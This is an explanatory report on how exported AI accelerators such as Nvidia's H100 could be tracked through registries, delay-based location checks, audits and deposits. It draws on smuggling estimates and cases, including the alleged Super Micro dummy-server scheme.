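# Verifying the location and retirement of AI accelerators through audits and deposits

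## Which chips are tracked, and how do they go missing?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed for data centres, is the usual reference point. Customers usually buy these chips already installed in servers, rack-mounted computers that commonly hold eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network hardware. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* put the price of an eight-chip server at around $300,000 in 2024. It also cited a Wall Street Journal investigation about a student who accepted $600 to carry six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs.

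The United States has restricted exports of powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, saying they could strengthen the Chinese military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the licensing rules. Its export category 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Whether an exporter needs a licence for either depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

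The destinations that require a licence have changed several times. According to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, BIS tightened the rules in 2023, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce it. A company in Singapore could therefore buy advanced chips for its data centre without a licence for more than two years, until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

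A buyer's address also does not show whether a sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo needs a licence wherever its subsidiary operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises the guidance. American accelerators can also be in China legally. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported by Head Topics. An inspector who finds an accelerator in Shenzhen therefore needs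 to know which accelerator it is before they can tell whether it was smuggled.

Diversion means transferring a chip to a place, an owner or a use that its export authorisation does not allow. Researchers have studied smuggling into China more than any other form. Selling a chip to a forbidden buyer inside a permitted country is also diversion, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

### One chip, from designer to scrap

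Nvidia designs the H100, and contractors, mostly in Taiwan, make it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from a reseller, usually a smaller firm supplied by one of a few large distributors (the main ones are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). The official record is probably at its best when a shipment leaves the United States, because the exporter then files its details electronically and BIS can read the filing.

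Manufacturers start to lose track of chips among the resellers, who are numerous, small and spread across the world. A manufacturer can track its immediate customers and perhaps the buyers after them. Tracking chips to the end user would be prohibitively expensive, as Tom's Hardware argued in *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, and might drive honest customers away.

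Chips also disappear in transit under false descriptions. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport that were declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Smugglers have also relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to press interviews with Chinese sellers collected in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Checks over a network can't help at this stage because a chip in a crate has no power or connection.

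A chip that reaches its declared data centre may later leave. BIS's files show the total that exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, but not what the customer still has. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The largest known discrepancy between imports and inventory is at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's own count across the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Chips in storage might account for part of the difference. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. The US statement on the criminal investigation announced no charges, according to Business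 Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Chips can also become harder to track once their first owner passes them on. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Leasing complicates record-keeping because the chips move to a new holder without changing owner.

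Last, the chip breaks or becomes obsolete, and somebody throws it out or claims to have done so. Breakage alone is an implausible explanation for large losses. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 136,000 would lose roughly 600 chips a year. One supercomputing centre may not be typical, but the rate would have to be about 80 times higher to reach 50,000. However, when a data centre replaces an entire generation of hardware, tens of thousands of chips can legitimately leave service within months, and an outsider can't use a failure rate to tell whether they were scrapped or resold.

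### Who answers for a resold chip

Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller does with the goods only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under BIS guidance, an exporter must inquire if it sees a warning sign, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's needs. It also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage talk about end use. But a seller who asks the right questions and receives plausible lies appears to have met the duty to inquire.

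Foreign resellers are themselves liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company on its own authority. A criminal case requires an indictment by the Justice Department and then extradition, and the evidence tends to be in company records and warehouses that American investigators cannot access without the host government's help.

This arrangement favors shell companies, which exist only to hold or pass on goods. A shell gives the seller a clean-looking customer, so the seller doesn't know of any violation. The shell has broken the law, but it may have no staff or assets by the time BIS traces the chips. A fine then costs the people behind it very little, and they can register another company. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Nettrix, a company it says the banned Chinese firm Sugon formed to acquire Nvidia chips. BIS wrote a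 rule to extend its restrictions from certain listed companies to their affiliates, but then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it extended the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

China has long smuggled American technology, but this has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, according to CNAS. CNAS also calculated that the likely profits from just three reported chip smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. Prosecutors have since become more active. The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, Business Today reports. But these penalties come only after the chips are lost, and only if someone can find and reach the culprit, which is the main reason to collect a deposit from the buyer beforehand.

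### How many chips have gone missing

Nobody has counted the missing chips. The two main published estimates both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which analysts set a plausible range for each unknown quantity, repeatedly draw random values from those ranges, and look at the spread of the resulting totals.

CNAS modelled chip smuggling to China in 2024 through two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock on to China. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these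 data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, covered the period through the end of 2025 and measured in H100-equivalents, which convert newer and older chips into H100s by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Its estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with 90% confidence, and a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

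- **Diversion.** The analysts added up chips alleged to have gone missing in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in their table of cases. They marked the sum down for allegations that may be false or overstated and up for smuggling that nobody noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), then allowed for chips that bypass the open market. This gave about 700,000.

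The wide ranges are justified. The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light, and Epoch AI's central guess of 25% relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers, make up nearly nine tenths of the tallied allegations, and no court has ruled on most of the tally. The resale estimate takes much of its method and several of its numbers from CNAS, so their rough agreement is weaker corroboration than it appears. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is slightly inconsistent with an interval that starts at 290,000.

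Customs records can also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Individual smuggled shipments are much harder to identify. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total.

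For a registry or a deposit scheme, the number of physical chips matters more than their combined speed. Epoch AI estimates that number at about 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent remotely. US rules generally permitted such rentals until the November 2026 rule restricted them.

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being diverted. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz quoted him alongside Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, who said "It's happening." Huang argued partly from the size of the hardware, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and does not fit in a backpack. That applies to the largest systems, but smugglers can use freight companies. Taiwanese prosecutors allege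 that one network sent 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China and tried to send another 56, which the coast guard seized. They indicted an Nvidia manager as the network's "core figure", NDTV Profit reports, while Nvidia says its own investigation found no sign that he knew of the scheme.

By December 2026 the claim had narrowed. In prepared remarks to lawmakers, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. This may well be true, and prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target. But the claim is about what Nvidia believed, which is close to the legal test, and it is compatible with every estimate above.

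### Identity, place and end of life

To account for an exported chip, an outside party has to establish which chip it is, where it is and, eventually, that it has left service. These checks use different tools, and strong evidence for one can be worthless for another.

A chip can be identified by its serial number, but the label can be moved to another device. Attestation is harder to fake. The chip, which must be powered on, uses a secret cryptographic key to answer a challenge, proving that this particular device is responding. A chip registry would record every chip's serial number, owner, location and status, and would be kept up to date after resale or retirement. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one. CNAS has recommended a duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, and these notices could be used to update the registry. A registry contains only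 what people report, so it needs the other tools to catch false entries.

The least intrusive way to check where a chip is now is delay-based location verification, which uses the reply time between the chip and a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) to set an upper limit on the distance between them. An inspector from BIS or from an export auditor (a proposed kind of private firm that BIS would accredit) can also visit. BIS can also issue a random return request, which is a demand to send in a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

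| Tool | Which chip is it? | Where is it now? | Is its working life over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Links serial number to owner | Last reported place | Last reported status |
| Attestation | Yes, while the chip has power | No | No |
| Delay-based location verification | Only together with attestation | Maximum distance from a landmark server | No |
| On-site inspection | Yes, if the labels are genuine | Yes, on the day | Only if the inspector watches the destruction |
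| Random return request | Yes, on arrival | Yes, for the chips drawn | No, the holder gets the chip back |
| Verified return or destruction | Needs an identity check first | Settled by the return or destruction | Yes |

Decommissioning means taking a chip permanently out of use, by returning it to an authorised party or destroying it. None of the ten mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald describe is designed to prove that this has happened. A chip that stops answering a landmark server may be broken, unplugged, in a warehouse or running in another country with its outside connection cut. The holder usually knows which, but has little reason under the general rules to produce proof. A deposit would give the holder a reason, because the buyer would pay it on delivery and recover it only by proving return or destruction. A surety bond, in which a third party promises to pay a fixed sum if the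 holder fails to provide that proof, would also give the holder a reason. Neither would itself prove anything about the chip, and the deposit appears so far to be only an idea for AI accelerators.

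## How can a chip show over a network where it is?

Satellite positioning would be a poor way to catch smugglers, though an accelerator could in principle work out its position as a phone does and report the result. Data centres are full of metal and radio interference, so a receiver inside one may get no usable signal. The civilian GPS signal is also unencrypted, so a chip's holder can feed the receiver a false one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites researchers who did this for about $200. Others used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything. Receivers that resist false signals need extra antennas or sensors, which would probably not fit on the chip. Looking up the chip's internet address is no more reliable, because the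 holder has considerable control over which address outsiders see.

The IAPS report recommends verifying a chip's location by measuring signal delay. A cheating holder can easily add delay but can hardly reduce it, because no signal travels faster than light. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, while IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. This is often enough, because export rules are mostly about countries.

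### The procedure

A separate implementation plan, confusingly also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, describes how such a system could run. A single check goes roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, and the landmark sends it a challenge, a number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. The landmark compares the signature with a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip, which establishes which chip answered.
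3. The landmark measures the time between sending a message and receiving the reply. It does this about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only slow a reply down.
4. The landmark converts the shortest time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.
5. The operators repeat the check over hours or days and flag the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

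The owner has to cooperate, at least by changing the firewall settings that would normally block such messages. Most accelerators can't run a network protocol themselves, so the server's ordinary processor handles the connection and passes on messages that the accelerator has signed. If that processor could copy the key or sign messages itself, the landmark would locate only the processor, and the accelerator could be anywhere. The implementation plan therefore requires that the processor only relay signatures.

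### How far away can the chip be?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels at *v* kilometres per millisecond, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

With *v* = 200, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. The formula leaves out the time the chip takes to answer and the detours in the cables. Both lengthen *t*, so the limit is still valid, but looser than necessary.

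Some signals, including those sent by radio and satellite, travel faster than light does in glass. A cautious inspector can therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. Each millisecond of round-trip time then means the chip could be up to 150 km away. With this looser limit, the test fails to confirm the location of more chips that are where their owners say they are. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS thought this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

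Suppose a company declares that a rack of H100s is in Singapore, and a landmark in the city receives a signed reply from one of the chips in 2 ms. That chip is within 200 km of the landmark, or 300 km on the cautious assumption. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away, and Shenzhen is further, so the chip was not in southern China when it replied.

| Round trip to a Singapore landmark | Maximum distance, fibre | Maximum distance, vacuum | Is Hainan ruled out? |
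|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only on the fibre assumption |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

The 2 ms reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. A circle of 200 km also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and several Indonesian islands. If the export licence names a site in Singapore but the holder has moved the rack across the strait to Johor, the check will miss the move unless other nearby landmarks narrow the area down.

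The 40 ms reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Shenzhen or next door to the landmark on a badly routed connection. Real networks can be slow even over short distances. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 ms could have come from anywhere.

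This asymmetry makes the method useful against smugglers. A holder who delays the replies gets an inconclusive result, and the inspector can set a hard cut-off and treat any slower chip as not shown to be outside the restricted area. In Singapore the cut-off would be about 20 ms on the fibre assumption and 13 ms on the cautious one. If a chip is outside the restricted area but replies too slowly, its owner has to fix the connection or prove the chip's location another way.

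### When the border is close

IAPS uses Gdansk in Poland as a hard case because the Russian city of Kaliningrad is about 100 km away, and Russia is also off limits for these chips. A landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrives in less than 1 ms, or about 0.67 ms if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Russian border is nearer than the city, so the true cut-off would be lower.

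Moving the landmark doesn't help. To clear a chip, the reply must arrive before light could make the round trip from the landmark to the nearest forbidden point, but it can't arrive before light could make the round trip from the landmark to the chip. The difference is all the time left for detours, queues and the chip's own work, and by simple geometry it is never longer than light's round trip between the chip and the border. A chip in Singapore has almost 20 ms to spare with any well-placed landmark, while one in Gdansk has at most 1 ms. That might be enough for a landmark in the same building, but one across the country would need an almost perfectly direct cable.

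Inspectors can get a tighter estimate by calibrating the system. Landmarks at known places time messages to one another and record how far a signal usually gets in a given time on real networks, which is much less than the distance light could travel. The implementation plan cites a European test in which 80 landmarks gave a median error under 100 km, and similar precision in the United States with 450. But calibrated estimates assume typical connections. In the proposed calibration, about 5% of known distances exceed the supposed maximum even when nobody cheats, and a holder with an unusually fast private line could appear closer than they are. The speed-of-light limit avoids both problems but gives a looser estimate. Inspectors therefore have to trade accuracy against security, though near a border they need both.

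The implementation plan suggests adding landmarks in such areas, or an antenna for authenticated satellite signals. The European Galileo system offers these signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. IAPS points out that extra landmarks cost money and that those closest to a hostile state are the easiest for it to tamper with. For a data centre an hour's drive from the border of a prohibited country, an inspector's visit may work better.

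### Where the check can fail

A relay between the chip and the landmark makes the signal's journey longer. As long as the secret key stays inside the chip, a relay can't make a distant chip seem closer than the speed of light allows, though it can blur or shift a calibrated estimate. The method's security therefore depends on the key. Anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer for the chip, and the landmark would then time the wrong device. Smugglers can keep a chip indefinitely, which gives a capable laboratory plenty of time to try to extract the key.

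Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint, which is a pattern in the chip's behavior caused by small differences in manufacture. This method needs no stored key that someone could extract. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with 100% accuracy at best. The abstract doesn't state how many GPUs they tested.

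Fingerprinting is a promising answer to key extraction, but these results can't establish that it would work on an exported fleet. Even if a method identified 100 chips out of 100 correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 3,000 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. A working system would also have to recognise a chip after years of heat and wear, and resist attempts to imitate the chip's fingerprint.

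Attackers could also compromise the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Some algorithms tolerate a minority of false readings, and operators can keep landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them. A single landmark is enough to verify a chip in Singapore, so the operator would want several, run independently, in case one is compromised.

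The most ordinary failure is that a chip doesn't respond because it is in transit, switched off or cut off from the network. The implementation plan would require owners to report resale and decommissioning, so that the chip registry could be used to identify unexplained failures to respond, but someone would still have to investigate them. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips failed to respond or answered too slowly for innocent reasons, there would be 1,000 chips to follow up.

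How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is cheating. IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear exposure, including some that would spend substantial sums to avoid it, because they would have to keep their story consistent month after month. A government that doesn't mind being caught could probably get around the method, at some expense and with occasional mistakes. The Senate sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks, accept this. "No tool is foolproof", according to a document from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Most known smuggling cases involve shell companies, false paperwork and relabelled boxes, and the method is suited to smugglers of this kind.

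### Prototype and cost

A prototype already exists for the H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary and report no error rates. It shows that the chip can take part in a timed exchange, but not how the system would perform across a continent. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet controls its own data centres and has no reason to falsify its chips' locations.

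Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to the IAPS report, but its summary gives less than $1 million for setting up the system and maintaining it for several years. The number of landmarks could explain much of the difference. IAPS thinks a few would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for every large city. Operators could rent most of them from cloud companies.

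Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small for this industry. It would buy about 42 eight-chip servers at the 2024 price. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the methods the Chip Security Act would accept, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The other methods are site inspections and sworn statements by companies. The larger expense may be paying staff to investigate chips that fail the check.

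### Can Nvidia locate its chips?

Nvidia's account of how a chip can show its location has changed over the past year, and its public statements have not always matched what it reportedly said in private. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), by December 2025 the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and had demonstrated it privately. Customers would be able to choose whether to install it. The software used confidential computing, a set of security features that protect data while a chip processes it and let the chip prove its identity. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers.

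Nvidia markets the product, called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health and performance of their GPUs across many sites. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Infobae reports that when MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking in early October, the company avoided the question and replied that the diversion found so far was negligible compared with the computing power China already has.

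Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in Congress who co-sponsors the bill, then gave a different account of Nvidia's position. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an interest in the claim because it helps his bill. But the claim fits what Reuters had reported eleven months earlier, and it is hard to see why Nvidia would build and demonstrate a location feature that it considered infeasible.

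Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026 and announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips in Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The software apparently remains optional for other customers. Three days later Huang told a Senate committee that smuggled chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. His prepared testimony also presented Fleet Intelligence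 as a way to detect diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

These statements are compatible. Tracing a chip through a chain of resellers is difficult, but a chip that is switched on and connected can show roughly where it is, even if no one knows who sold it. Nvidia now says publicly that it can locate chips this way.

Nvidia has not explained how well its software can show where a chip is. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify location during audits. The software on the customer's server is open source and only reads data, which it sends to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. That data includes network delay and is signed with the chip's certificate, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị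 GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register. A delay-based check would need this data. If Nvidia relied mainly on internet addresses instead, the result would be much easier to falsify, and the company has not published enough for an outsider to tell which method it relies on.

The tool's coverage is also limited. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The tool works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but TecnoAndroid reports that its attestation feature covers only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, an H100's location report would lack the proof of identity that makes such a report useful. Nvidia also hasn't announced any penalty for a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now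 comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Some customers may want to take part. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that the sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. A buyer who expects a faster licence has more reason to keep the chips connected than one who is simply ordered to.

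### Backdoors, kill switches and privacy

Location checks have raised suspicions of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) and kill switches (means of disabling it remotely) from the start. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. The episode showed that even discussing tracking could lose the company sales, because a customer who suspects American control over a chip has a reason to buy a Chinese one.

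Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that it doesn't want them either and that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the passage the group quotes, which only prevents the bill from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer that chose to add one would not obviously break that clause.

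The group's technical argument is stronger. A timing check only requires a chip to sign a number and send it back. The chip doesn't have to accept commands, and nobody needs the power to slow it down or switch it off. Parameter, an investor news site, reports that Nvidia says its own software has no remote shutdown. But any new code that can use a chip's secret key gives attackers another target, so Avellar and Grunewald want only a limited interface between this function and the rest of the chip. Open-source software on the server also helps, since customers can inspect what it does.

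Critics have better grounds for worrying about what timing checks could lead to. According to Reuters, Foster's original 2025 plan combined location tracking with a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027. The IAPS report and the implementation plan both discuss throttling or disabling chips that fail a check. A foreign buyer can therefore accept that a timing check is harmless and still fear that it is a first step towards the United States controlling the chips remotely.

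IAPS argues that the method allows no invasive monitoring by one side, because it only lets owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. That is a fair description of the timing check, since the operator of a landmark needs to learn only which chip answered and how long it took. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power consumption, temperature and system configuration, and sends it to the company that sold the chips. Power readings could reveal how heavily a customer uses its hardware and when.

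## How do audits establish that the chips are still there?

An auditor compares a list of the chips that should be at a site with the hardware that is actually there. This can account for chips that network checks can't reach because they are in a box, unplugged or cut off from the internet. The result depends on the quality of the list and on how closely the auditor examines the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald rate the main methods by how hard they would be to evade, based on their own judgement rather than tests.

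| Method | What a clean result shows | Main costs | What it can miss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | The paperwork is complete and consistent | Staff or software time | Forged papers, later resales | Low |
| On-site inspection | Matching hardware was there that day | Travel, staff, access to the building | Replicas with real labels, removal after the visit | High |
| Live video | Matching hardware was in front of the camera | Cameras or the holder's staff | Replicas, synthetic video | Medium |
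| Random return request | The holder could produce the chips drawn | Shipping, spare chips, trained staff at US posts | Small losses, chips fetched back in time | High |

### The list of chips

In a document check, an auditor traces a random sample of chips through the paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order, the buyer's statement of end use and the exporter's electronic filing. The auditor then uses the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving report to check whether the goods moved as declared. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading on an online platform run by BIS. BIS already has the authority to review these documents, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

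An auditor has little access to records beyond the first foreign sale, so this check mainly shows that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. A competent forger can defeat it. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over smuggled servers, including an Nvidia manager and reportedly two Super Micro employees. They allege that the group helped forge documents to cover up the exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

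The other methods also need a list, because an inspector can't notice that a chip is missing without knowing that it should be there. Some foreign data centres already keep one. BIS approves certain operators in advance as Data Center Validated End Users, and they must maintain inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the inventory record-keeping requirement to other holders. Ideally their proposed chip registry would also include re-exports from third countries, but that requires help from re-exporters and foreign governments, some of whom may refuse. The registry would also reveal contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same serial number.

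Each registry entry should link the serial number on the chip's label to the certificate that the chip uses for attestation. Without that link, an inspector who read the label and queried the chip could not tell whether the two belonged together. The entry should also name the server that contains the chip, since an inspector walking between racks sees servers rather than individual chips. The inspector should get the list of chips from BIS or the exporter, because a holder who has sold some chips could leave them off.

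Inspections can be useful even when the list is poor. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of an inspector who knows only that a very large number of chips should be at an address, and finds a building that could not hold them.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men associated with the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors did not charge the company.

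The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment alleging that a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

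As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

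The defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers for auditors to inspect. One compliance auditor apparently didn't see even the replicas in person. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

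Some dummies from a company audit in August 2025 allegedly reappeared that December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the visit, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

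Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027, and Chang has not yet appeared in court, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due in March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but prosecutors have yet to prove the charges against Chang and Liaw.

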